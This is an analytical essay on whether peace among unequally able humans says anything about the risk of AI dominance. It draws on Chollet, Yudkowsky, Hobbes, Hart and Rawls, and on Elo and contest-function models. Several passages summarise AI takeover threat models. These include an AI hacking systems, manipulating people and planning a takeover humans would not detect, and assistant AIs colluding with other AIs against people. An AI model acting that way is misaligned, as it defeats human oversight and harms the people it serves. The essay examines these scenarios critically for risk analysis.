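# Human Ability Differences, AI Capability Gaps and the Balance of Power

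## The argument and its premises

People differ in intelligence, yet the most intelligent do not rule the rest, and no single person dominates human society. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that superior intelligence will not let an AI system dominate humans or other AI systems either. The usual reply is that humans can hold one another in check because they are nearly equal in cognitive ability, whereas an AI system might be much further ahead of any human, or any rival AI, than one human ever is of another. In that case, peace among humans would be weak evidence about AI.

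François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, wrote an essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves far past the human level in a short time. He argued that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, the rare people with extremely high IQs would solve problems long thought unsolvable and "would take over the world", but they don't. Chollet concluded that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools, science and other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

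The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun made a similar-sounding remark about desire in the Time interview *Yann LeCun*, where he said that the most intelligent humans are mostly not the ones who want to lead. An AI with no wish to dominate might leave humans alone whatever the difference in ability, but whether AI systems will want to dominate is a separate question from whether they could if they tried.

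### The five premises

Let capability be how well a person or system performs cognitive tasks, and let power be the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against resistance. A capability gap is then the difference in capability between two agents. In these terms the reply to Chollet comes to five premises:

1. Human pluralism, a lasting situation in which many people with different aims coexist and none dominates, depends partly on rough equality of capability.
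2. The human range, the spread of capability from the least to the most able people, is small compared with what is possible.
3. Capability gaps involving AI, whether between a human and an AI or between two AIs, could be much larger than any gap between humans.
4. A larger capability gap gives a larger power gap.
5. The gap lasts long enough for the side that is ahead to use it.

The idea that equality keeps the peace is an old one in political philosophy, found in Thomas Hobbes and H. L. A. Hart. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, offers a recent version, arguing that theories of legitimate government assume governors and governed have roughly equal cognitive abilities. A legislature can delegate a task to a central bank because it can watch how the bank performs and take the task back. If the bank understood the legislature far better than the legislature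 understood the bank, that check would weaken. Rost writes about authority, which is narrower than peace in general, so the argument only partly supports premise 1. But premise 1 is a modest claim, since it doesn't require equality to be the only thing keeping people from dominating one another.

Yudkowsky is the main defender of the claim that the human range of intelligence is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model* he draws a scale of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein are very close together, and in his reply to Chollet he gives a biological reason for this. Suppose a complex mental ability has ten necessary parts, and half the population carries each part. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parts, so all ten occur together in about one person in a thousand (one half to the tenth power is 1/1024). That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex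 machinery must therefore be nearly universal in the species, and a genius has the same machinery as everybody else. It is less certain that similar machinery leads to similar performance, because small differences in parts can make large differences in results.

Differences between brains and computers support premise 3. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists constraints on the human brain, such as cell count, energy and signalling frequency, and notes that some possible artificial systems escape some or all of them. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of the birth canal, which could widen only so far before it hindered walking. This limit held back the evolution of larger brains, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In a 2014 passage reproduced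 in *AI as IA* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the extreme case, superintelligence, as an intellect well beyond human performance in nearly every domain that matters. Premise 3 claims only what could happen and does not predict how far real systems will go.

Premise 5 concerns how long a lead lasts. A lead of a week may be worthless, while the same lead held for several years might amount to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to permit complete world domination. The length of a lead depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to rivals and the public. One measure of diffusion is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leading models.

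### Capability and power

Premise 4 links capability to power, but a more capable person can easily have less power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is less capable but has far more power because he draws on what generations of other people discovered and built.

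In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build much of their case on the distinction between capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they attribute the growth of human power to technology, since human biology has changed little. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising but dispute that power must follow. They look to auditing, monitoring and restricted access to keep capable systems from acquiring it. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, but does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

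Defenders of premise 4 reply that the link between capability and power is plain once the gap is big enough. Yudkowsky's example is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Bostrom names particular routes to power. As Holden Karnofsky summarises them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an AI with "cognitive superpowers" could break into software across the world, manipulate people, build up wealth, design weapons and plan a takeover that humans would not detect in time. Each of these routes needs its own evidence. Even a strong link between capability and power would hold only if other things were equal. Grace knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh any disadvantage in money, allies or social standing, and premise 4 does not provide one.

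### A unit for capability gaps

Talk of large and small gaps is loose without a unit, and chess has one. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

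Two players with equal ratings have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5 each. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead raises it to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10^(D/400), so it grows tenfold with every further 400 points.

The formula can also convert odds into an implied rating. In Yudkowsky's fable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player puts his odds against a visiting International Master at forty to sixty. If the master is rated 2400, those odds imply that the player is rated about 2330, which is far above his actual level. He protests that no single number can capture his style of play, which is true but doesn't invalidate the rating. Elo ratings predict well because chess results are mostly transitive, meaning that if one player usually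 beats another, who usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third too.

Chess ratings also suggest an objection to premise 2. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, which by the formula is a ratio of 100,000 to 1. She puts the difference between amateur and random play at perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from a chess forum. If these figures are even roughly right, people do not seem nearly identical in chess ability. But the figures don't show how much better than the best human a player could be, and premise 2 compares human differences with the full range of what is possible. Chess ratings are also a poor measure of power, since both players start with the same pieces and neither can add to them.

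### What follows, and what does not

The first three premises are enough to weaken the human record as evidence. A little probability makes the reasoning clearer. Take two hypotheses. On the scaling hypothesis, large capability gaps bring large power gaps. On the saturation hypothesis, more capability adds little or no power beyond roughly the level of the best humans. The observation is that no human genius has come to dominate the rest. Bayes' rule then gives

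odds for scaling afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | scaling) / P(observation | saturation)

If the human range is narrow, no genius was ever far enough ahead to dominate, so the observation that none did is likely under both hypotheses. If its probability is 0.8 under scaling and 0.95 under saturation, someone who started at 50 percent for scaling should move only to about 46 percent. If the human range is wide, scaling should have produced ruling geniuses, so the probability of seeing none under scaling might be 0.1. The same person should then give scaling less than 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the argument depends on premise 2.

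Yudkowsky makes the same point without figures. He finds it easy to imagine worlds in which the legendary mathematician John von Neumann is no more impressive than he was in ours, but a mind with a brain a hundred times larger, thinking a million times faster, gets a great deal done. Von Neumann's record therefore does not show that such a mind would achieve little in our world. Yudkowsky also gives a counterexample to the assumption that the best humans show the limits of cognition. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, starting from only the rules, taught itself to play far above any human in three days, which no human could have done alone. This refutes the assumption as a general rule, but it is weaker evidence about gaining power, because a program can practise Go against itself, while gaining power means dealing with people who resist.

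None of this shows that an AI will dominate. If the human record is nearly uninformative about large gaps, it cannot support a forecast of domination any better than a forecast of peace. The positive case requires premises 4 and 5, and even all five premises together show only that some AI could come to dominate. The AI or the people directing it would still have to want that, and the others would have to fail to combine against it in time. The human record is also still informative about capabilities near the human range. Geniuses do not rule, and an AI only somewhat more capable than the best person would be in much the same position, at least as far as its intelligence goes.

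The main replies concern different premises. If power saturates, premise 4 fails beyond the saturation point, however large the capability gap becomes. If diffusion is fast, premise 5 fails, because rivals catch up before the leader can exploit its lead. Someone who accepts either reply can still agree that human peace is poor evidence about AI, while expecting pluralism to survive for other reasons. The claim that humans already differ widely in ability threatens the argument more, because it removes premise 2 and so restores much of the force of Chollet's original inference.

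### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Premise 3 covers both the gap between humans and AI and the gap between one AI and another. If a dozen companies had equally capable systems, all far beyond any human, no AI would be more capable than its rivals, but humans could still lose everything. Karnofsky makes this point in response to the suggestion that wide access to AI would create a balance of power. He argues that if AIs collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate, what matters is how their total number and resources compare with those of humans.

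A large number of AIs could create a power gap even if no individual AI were more capable than a person. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends on running the system taking far less computing power than training it.

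People can also become more capable, because they use AI too. According to the blog Windows on Theory, chess is misleading here because a chess player has to play without help, whereas people in a real conflict can use every tool they have. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art. It would easily outpace an artist working in 2015, but someone with the image generators available by the end of 2022 might almost keep up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI.

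This would protect people only if the AI they used were close in capability to the AI they faced, so the gap between humans and AI depends partly on the gap between AIs. The AI they used would also have to be on their side. Karnofsky thinks a takeover would be especially likely to succeed if the AIs that humans turned to for help were coordinating with the other AIs.

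## Why rough equality leads people to restrain one another

Premise 1 is that peace among humans depends partly on rough equality of capability. Philosophers have defended similar claims for more than three centuries, though usually about power in general rather than intelligence. In the most famous version, equality first leads to war.

### Equality as a cause of war

Thomas Hobbes made that version of the argument in 1651, in the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, which McCracken reprints in *Contractarianism*. Hobbes admits that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. Leaving aside science, which very few people have, he thinks people are even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience and equal time brings equal experience.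 He adds, half-jokingly, that the best sign of an equal distribution is that everyone is content with his share, and hardly anyone thinks he is short of wisdom.

Hobbes argues that this equality leads to conflict. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and can't both have it become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so each has reason to attack first and to keep mastering others until nobody is left who could endanger him. Even a person who would be happy with a modest holding has to behave this way, because some of his neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake. The result is a war of every man against every man. Only a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe can end it, so people escape the dangers of equality by deliberately creating a very large inequality.

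Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, doubts that tit-for-tat would help equals learn to cooperate without a sovereign. In this game-theory strategy for repeated dealings, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. The strategy needs low-risk first meetings, but in Hobbes's natural condition people may have to kill or be killed when they first meet. Killing the other person also removes a future danger, along with any future dealings.

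Rough equality also restrains people indirectly, by giving even the strongest a reason to want the fighting to stop. Hoekstra makes this argument in a later chapter on Hobbesian equality in Lloyd's collection *Hobbes Today* (2013). Suppose a strong man has only a 1 in 10 chance of dying in any fight. If he fights once a day, his chance of surviving the week is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. Strong and weak alike should then prefer life under a common authority, even if their chances of survival differ. Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes needs only to assume that no natural inequalities are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest".

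That condition is much weaker than near-equality, but an agent could still fail to meet it. An agent that won 9,999 of every 10,000 fights could fight daily for about nineteen years before its chance of having survived fell to one half, so it would have little reason to want a sovereign.

### What the strong owe to those who cannot resist

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thinks we would owe them gentle treatment as a matter of humanity. But we would not, properly speaking, owe them justice, and they could have no property rights against us, so only our compassion would restrain us. In his view, rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who live under them, and here the stronger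 side would gain nothing from such rules.

Hume's examples suggest that this limit is weak. Animals are plainly in this position. Hume writes that Europeans were so superior to the "Indians" that they were tempted to think the same of them, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he adds, men hold women in something like slavery. Men acting together have the bodily force to keep this up, but Hume thinks women can usually break the male alliance through charm and skill in dealing with people. The passage is dated, but it identifies a real defence, since a physically weaker group can sometimes persuade or divide the stronger one. Creatures that were also inferior in mind would lack this defence.

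The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart came closest to stating premise 1. In the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961; abridged as *Laws and Morals, by H.L.A. Hart*), he lists five truisms that explain why any workable society has certain rules, one of which is "approximate equality". People differ in strength and, Hart says, even more in intellect, but no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others without cooperation for more than a short period. Everyone therefore has reason to accept a system of forbearance and compromise, which is irksome at times but less so than unrestrained aggression.

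Hart disagrees with Hobbes about how equal people are in mental ability but reaches a similar conclusion, so his argument depends on a limit to how much power one person can have alone. He regards his truisms as facts that could have been otherwise. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own species. If people became invulnerable to one another, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

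John Rawls made the same idea a background condition of justice. In section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes the "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. People share a territory, and resources are moderately scarce. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can unite to block anyone's plans. Rawls says that people have roughly similar physical and mental powers, or at any rate that "no one among them can dominate the rest". The second condition is the one that matters, because similar powers are only one way to meet it. Unequal people could also meet it if the others could reliably combine against the strongest.

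### Artificial persons and the circumstances of justice

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask what would happen to Rawls's conditions if some AI systems became citizens. They define an artificial person as a system with the two capacities Rawls requires of a person in political matters, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. They do not think current systems have these capacities, but they think developers may soon be able to build systems that do.

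Rough equality among humans depends on each person having a single body that can be hurt, will die, and cannot be in two places at once. An AI system with only ordinary human ability could easily copy itself, merge the copies, restore an earlier version of itself and last indefinitely. Only the available computing power would limit the number of copies. Karnofsky's point about large numbers of AIs would then apply.

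Scarcity would also change, because artificial persons would need computing power and energy, not food and shelter. Data centres still draw on resources that humans use, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt whether this overlap would make humans and artificial persons depend on each other as people do. They recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city. Without that dependence, an artificial person might be fully able to cooperate on fair terms but have no self-interested reason to do so.

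They leave open whether such a system would be roughly equal to us in Rawls's sense. That seems right, because copies run on machines, and whoever can cut the power has control over them that doesn't depend on intelligence.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar disagree with Hume about what the strong owe the weak. They think a being with the two capacities has claims of justice because of those capacities, however weak it is, so humans would keep their claims against a far more powerful AI. But premise 1 is about what keeps the strong from taking what they want, and a valid claim does not stop them by itself.

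### When does attack pay?

A small model makes the mechanism exact. Two sides dispute something worth 1 in total. The stronger has strength x and the weaker has strength y, and the stronger wins a war with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

This is a contest function, a formula that turns the strengths of two sides into a chance of winning. The exponent m measures how much an advantage in strength affects the outcome. At m = 0 the war is a coin toss, and as m grows, even a small advantage makes victory almost certain. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the same function and calls a contest with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding".

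The formula has some theoretical basis. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reports Stergios Skaperdas's result that any contest function meeting a certain set of conditions has the form f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), where f increases with strength. One of the conditions is anonymity, meaning that only the strengths matter and not who has them. Choosing f(x) = x^m gives the formula above. The Elo formula is a special case with m = 1 and a player's strength set at 10^(rating/400), so a 400-point lead is a strength ratio of 10.

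Suppose that peace gives each side half of the total, while war destroys 30 percent and leaves the rest to the winner. Attacking is then worth 0.7p to the stronger side, where p is its chance of winning. That beats the 0.5 it gets from peace only if p is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. In terms of strength, (x/y)^m has to exceed 2.5.

| Strength ratio | m | Stronger side's chance | Value of attacking | Better than peace (0.50)? |
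|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.38 | No |
| 1.2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | No |
| 1.3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.45 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 0.9999 | 0.70 | Yes |

A side that is 20 percent stronger should keep the peace even when strength greatly affects the outcome, while a side that is ten times stronger should attack even at m = 1. These results support premise 1. But even the side that is ten times stronger should keep the peace if m is low enough, and if war destroyed at least half the total, attacking would not be worthwhile at any ratio. Some human peace may therefore result from the uncertainty and destructiveness of fighting and have little to do with equality.

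The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) that a situation without a ruler lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (low "decisiveness") and incomes stay above the minimum needed for survival.

Hirshleifer had earlier questioned whether the ratio of strengths is the right measure. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compared the ratio with the difference in strengths, which makes the chance of winning follow a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. Along the lower part of the curve, each added unit of strength raises that chance by more than the one before, and Hirshleifer thought this fitted military experience. The choice of measure matters when both sides grow. Suppose two rivals have strengths of 10 and 8, and both grow tenfold. Under the ratio formula, their odds stay the same. Under a difference formula that first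 gave the stronger side a 55 percent chance, the growth would raise that to about 88 percent. If the difference is the right measure, rivals who grow at the same rate could therefore become less evenly matched.

Equals never fight in the model without surprise, because attacking is worth only 0.35 to either of them. Hobbes's equals do fight, because they can attack by surprise. If striking first multiplies the attacker's strength by s, equals should attack at m = 1 when s is above 2.5. At m = 4, a 26 percent boost in strength is enough. Equality therefore restrains people only where surprise gives a smaller advantage than this, or where somebody punishes the attacker afterwards. Hobbes observes that people still lock their doors at night in a country with laws and armed officers.

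Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, argues that an artificial equality of power could keep Hobbesian states largely at peace, although natural equality has the opposite effect on individuals. This may be partly because a surprise attack is less likely to destroy a state than to kill a sleeping person.

### Combining against the strongest

So far there have been only two sides, but Hart and Rawls are concerned with one person against everyone else. Suppose twenty agents of strength 1 face one agent of strength 10, and the twenty can add their strengths together. At m = 1, the lone agent wins with probability 10/30, or 0.33. If peace gives it half, attacking is worth only 0.23, so it should stay at peace. If its strength is 100 instead, its chance of winning rises to 100/120, or 0.83. Attacking is then worth 0.58, so the coalition no longer deters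 it.

Half is a generous share for one agent among twenty-one, however. With equal shares for all, peace would give the lone agent about 0.05 of the total, and even at strength 10 it would do better by attacking. The harm from losing, which the model has so far set at zero, could still deter it. If defeat means death, the agent of strength 10 should hold back once it values its life at more than 0.28 of everything in dispute. The agent of strength 100 would have to value its life at more than three times the total. Fear of death can make up for a good deal of inequality, but an agent that could restore itself from a backup would have less to fear.

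Hobbes mentioned stealth and alliance together, but they protect the weak under different conditions. Suppose the agent of strength 10 fights the twenty weaker agents one at a time, and a single loss destroys it. At m = 1, it survives all twenty fights with probability 0.15, which is worse than its chance against them all together, because every fight is another chance to lose. At m = 4, it survives all twenty fights with probability 0.998, but its chance against the united twenty is only 0.06. So luck protects the weak when strength is not very decisive, but they need to unite when it is. An agent of strength 100 at m = 4 would almost certainly beat them either way.

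Adding strengths together also optimistically assumes that all twenty agents will fight. Each would rather let the others take the risk, and if half stay at home, the agent of strength 10 has an even chance. Hoekstra's chapter in Lloyd's collection records objections from Hobbes's own century. James Tyrrell pointed out in 1692 that strong men can form alliances too. Two agents of strength 10 would match the twenty. William Lucy complained in 1657 that by Hobbes's reasoning a fly could compete with a man, since enough flies together can do anything. Hoekstra reasonably concludes that if the weak need allies to match the strong, they are not equal as individuals.

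### Bargaining between unequal sides

A more serious weakness is that the model fixes the peaceful shares at half each. The strong attack under that assumption, but a much stronger side would have little reason to settle for half, and a weaker side would have little reason to insist on it. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, describe the conventional view that a costly fight is worse than a settlement if both sides have complete information.

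At a strength ratio of 10 and m = 1, the strong side expects 0.64 from war and the weak side 0.06, while war destroys the other 0.30. Any agreement that gives the strong side between 0.64 and 0.94 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. Such an agreement exists at every ratio, because war always leaves less to divide. In this model, a side gains from war when its share is too small for its strength, so inequality alone does not cause war.

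If each side's share equals its chance of winning, the weak side gets 9 percent of the total at a ratio of 10 and 1 percent at a ratio of 100. With m = 4, it gets only 0.01 percent at a ratio of 10. The two sides avoid war, but the strong side takes nearly everything. The weak side might still be comfortable if the total grew enough, since 1 percent of a total that has grown a hundredfold equals the entire original total. But an arrangement in which one side could set the terms would hardly be pluralistic. Premise 1 is more convincing as a claim that equality gives people a reason to offer one another a fair share than as a claim that equality leads to peace.

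Bargaining can also fail. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that offers a transfer to another group when their relative military strength is uncertain, and examines when a transfer can guarantee peace. In the simpler model here, if each side believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.525 from war. Those expectations add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. Near-equals are the most likely to be overconfident in this way. When one side is obviously ten times stronger, both are unlikely to be so confident, so inequality that everyone can see is safer in this respect.

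A growing gap is also dangerous because it can give the weak side a reason to fight early. Suppose the ratio is 10 today and will be 100 tomorrow. The weak side's share will fall from 0.09 to 0.01, while fighting today is worth 0.06. Unless the strong side can commit to today's terms, the weak side may do better to fight at once. Hobbes noticed that power tends to grow faster as it accumulates, since a reputation for power attracts followers, who bring more power. In a passage that Hoekstra quotes, he compares it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

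### Equality as something people must acknowledge

Hobbes may not have meant equality as a factual claim. Hoekstra collects passages in which Hobbes treats people as naturally unequal in strength, experience, reason and passion, which are all the natural powers he lists. In an early formulation, Hobbes writes that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality". Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, describes a reading on which natural law requires people to recognise one another as equals although they are not, because they would otherwise quarrel endlessly about who is superior and what follows from it. Hobbes calls the refusal to recognise others as equals "pride".

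If this reading is right, evidence that people differ widely in ability would not refute Hobbes, and peace among humans would come more from a shared practice than from similar brains. That practice might in principle include far more capable beings, but they would need a reason to join it. For humans, Hoekstra's reason is that people will not put up with unequal treatment in peace. That is a good reason to respect people only if they can make trouble for those who don't. So the objection reduces how much equality peace requires, but Hobbes still needs inequality to be less than overwhelming.

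### Power that comes from other people

People with similar intelligence have not ended up with equal power. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* quotes Hobbes counting riches, place of authority and friendship among the powers that people acquire by using their natural ones. A head of state may command a million soldiers while being no cleverer than many of them. In the model, x would have to include those soldiers, so the head of state's x would be enormously larger than an ordinary citizen's. Some rulers have dominated whole countries for decades, so near-equality of ability has not prevented domination on that scale and cannot fully explain human pluralism.

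Rough equality forces anyone who wants great power to get it through other people, which is why Hart's phrase "without cooperation" matters. A king has an army, but as Hoekstra notes, his footman may poison him and his chambermaid may stab him in his sleep. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can ignore orders. Such refusals often fail because each person is afraid to go first, but a ruler still has to keep enough people loyal or frightened all the time.

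An AI system that could run many thousands of copies of itself that shared its aims might not need human soldiers and officials, at least for work that software can do. It would still depend on the people who make its chips and keep its power stations running until machines could do those jobs too.

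## How widely humans differ in ability

Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, while Hart thought they differed more in intellect than in strength. Neither could have proved the other wrong, because intelligence, unlike length, has no natural unit. Nobody knows whether the step from a slow learner to an average one is as large as the step from an average learner to a genius. Anyone who calls the human range narrow or wide is relying on some measure, often without naming it.

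### What "narrow" can mean

Writers on AI have had at least four different claims in mind:

1. Design: human brains have nearly the same parts, connected in nearly the same way.
2. Performance: the most able people do a task only a little better than the least able.
3. Development effort: engineers who have built a machine as able as the least able person need little more work to match the most able.
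4. Effects on the world: the most able people change the world only a little more than the least able do.

A difference can be small by one measure and large by another. Two copies of a program may be almost identical in design, differing by a single character, yet one runs and the other crashes. When two sprinters finish a hundredth of a second apart, only one may become famous.

Intelligence has no natural unit, which makes it even harder to say how widely people differ. A scientist who produces ten times as much as a typical colleague might be ten times as intelligent, if output is proportional to intelligence. The same scientist might be only 10 percent more intelligent, if output grows with the 24th power of intelligence, since 1.1 to the 24th power is about 10. People look very different on the first description and almost identical on the second, but no measurement of output could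 decide between them, because they describe the same facts on different scales. The dispute is meaningful only when somebody names a thing to count, such as games won, papers published or years of engineering.

Premise 2 is about performance, so similar brain design is at most evidence for it. Development effort matters because it affects how long people will live alongside AI systems roughly as able as themselves, and so how much warning they will get before more capable ones arrive.

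### One species, one brain design

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The first shows the everyday view, with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee and places all four close together near the left end of a line that extends far to the right. Yudkowsky showed the second scale to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at a conference in 2006, and Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to culture. He had been reading science fiction about planet-sized brains since he was twelve, though he admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

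His serious argument is that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks". Distance along the line therefore stands for difference in brain design. Many readers have also taken it to stand for difference in performance, but that reading needs a separate argument.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, explains why the design should be so uniform. The calculation with ten necessary parts showed that a rare combination hardly ever comes together, and this essay adds the order in which the parts spread. A complex organ evolves one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only to those who have gene A, B brings little benefit until most of the population carries A, so each new gene builds on others that are already nearly universal. Birds of one species all have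 wings, though their feathers may be smoother or rougher. Einstein may have been lucky enough to get a dozen fairly common variants that worked well together, and each of his children would have inherited about half of them.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made the scholarly version of this argument much earlier, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They accept that genetic variation is substantial and makes every person biochemically unique, and they use the same reasoning about sexual reproduction to reconcile this with a universal human nature.

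Readers of Yudkowsky's essay found exceptions to his claim that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal". A gene B that helps only carriers of gene A can start to spread when only 20 percent of the population carries A, as long as B does no harm without A. If B gave carriers of A a 5 percent advantage, its average advantage across the population would be 1 percent, which is enough for natural selection to act on in a large population. Selection can also preserve differences. The sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria if they have one copy and makes them ill if they have two, so where malaria is common it neither becomes universal nor disappears. These exceptions show that "necessarily universal" is too strong, but they don't give anyone an organ of thought that other people lack, so the core of the argument survives.

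### Broken copies of a good design

Copies of the same design can perform very differently, because some may work badly. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) describes a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which reach a few hundred miles an hour while others barely crawl. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work that went into a fast one, so repairing it might take an afternoon, while getting from the first crude car to a rocket car might take two centuries. The similarity of the cars in the yard therefore gives their owner little reason to expect that a new car, built from scratch, will soon be racing along once it manages two miles an hour.

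Harmful mutations could have the same effect on brains. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 genes affect thinking, each has a 1 percent chance of being a harmful version, and each harmful version cuts performance by 5 percent. People would carry ten harmful versions on average, and about 96 percent would carry between 4 and 16. Someone with 16 would perform at only 54 percent of the level of someone with 4, although both have the same brain design.

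*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, argues that if mutations alone can produce a wide spread in ability, we should expect one whether intelligence is easy or hard to engineer. The spread is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI will improve. The similarity of human brains is weak evidence too. In Grace's most extreme example, a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, but when AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, this was no sign that it was about to pass the living.

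The mutation reply shows that similar design doesn't guarantee similar performance or little development effort. It doesn't establish that mutations cause most of the differences between people, and Grace says only that they might. It also concerns only levels of ability below the best humans, just as a population of damaged rocket cars shows how slow such a car can be, but not how fast somebody could make one.

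The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's scale convincing until he saw Grace's evidence, and in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) he looked for a way to accept both. He worried that the mutation reply leaves too much unexplained, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

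Alexander suggests that chess may be the wrong thing to measure. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks, and it is extremely slow however fast the computer is. Human brains might play chess in a similarly roundabout way. If so, the gap of roughly 2,000 Elo points between weak and excellent players measures how well people get an unsuitable organ to play chess, and is a poor measure of the organ itself. Alexander doubts that this is the whole explanation, because people also differ widely at driving, which relies on recognising objects and coordinating movement. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while at a level between the worst human drivers and the best.

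Alexander ends up taking seriously the idea that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale where mice score 10 and chimpanzees 20, the village idiot might score 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Brain volume gives this slight support, though it is a very weak proxy, as Alexander says. In one sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread is not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, which is 275 to 500. The idea would be little comfort to someone worried about AI, because if evolution covered such a large distance, from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein, in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

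### Measurements of human performance

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised widely used intelligence tests, tried to measure how widely people differ. According to William Stephenson's review, Wechsler searched the literature for large sets of measurements and found about ninety studies, each covering between roughly 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For each trait, he ranked people in groups of 1,000 and divided the value for the 999th person by the value for the 2nd, excluding the person at each end as a possible outlier.

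The ratios are small, at 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump and 2.44 for body weight. The mental measures were only slightly higher, at 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning task. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than we usually believe. He held that a genius is only slightly more capable than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in what they produce.

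Stephenson liked the book but thought its result for mental abilities depended on the units. University College London gave about 400 applicants a year a timed intelligence test, and by Wechsler's own method the scores ran from 50 to 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson thought that testing a wide enough range of people would push the ratio into the hundreds, since someone with 400 right answers scores 400 times as high as someone with one. Physical traits can't produce ratios this large, because a person with a pulse close to zero is dying, whereas a score close to zero on a hard test is ordinary.

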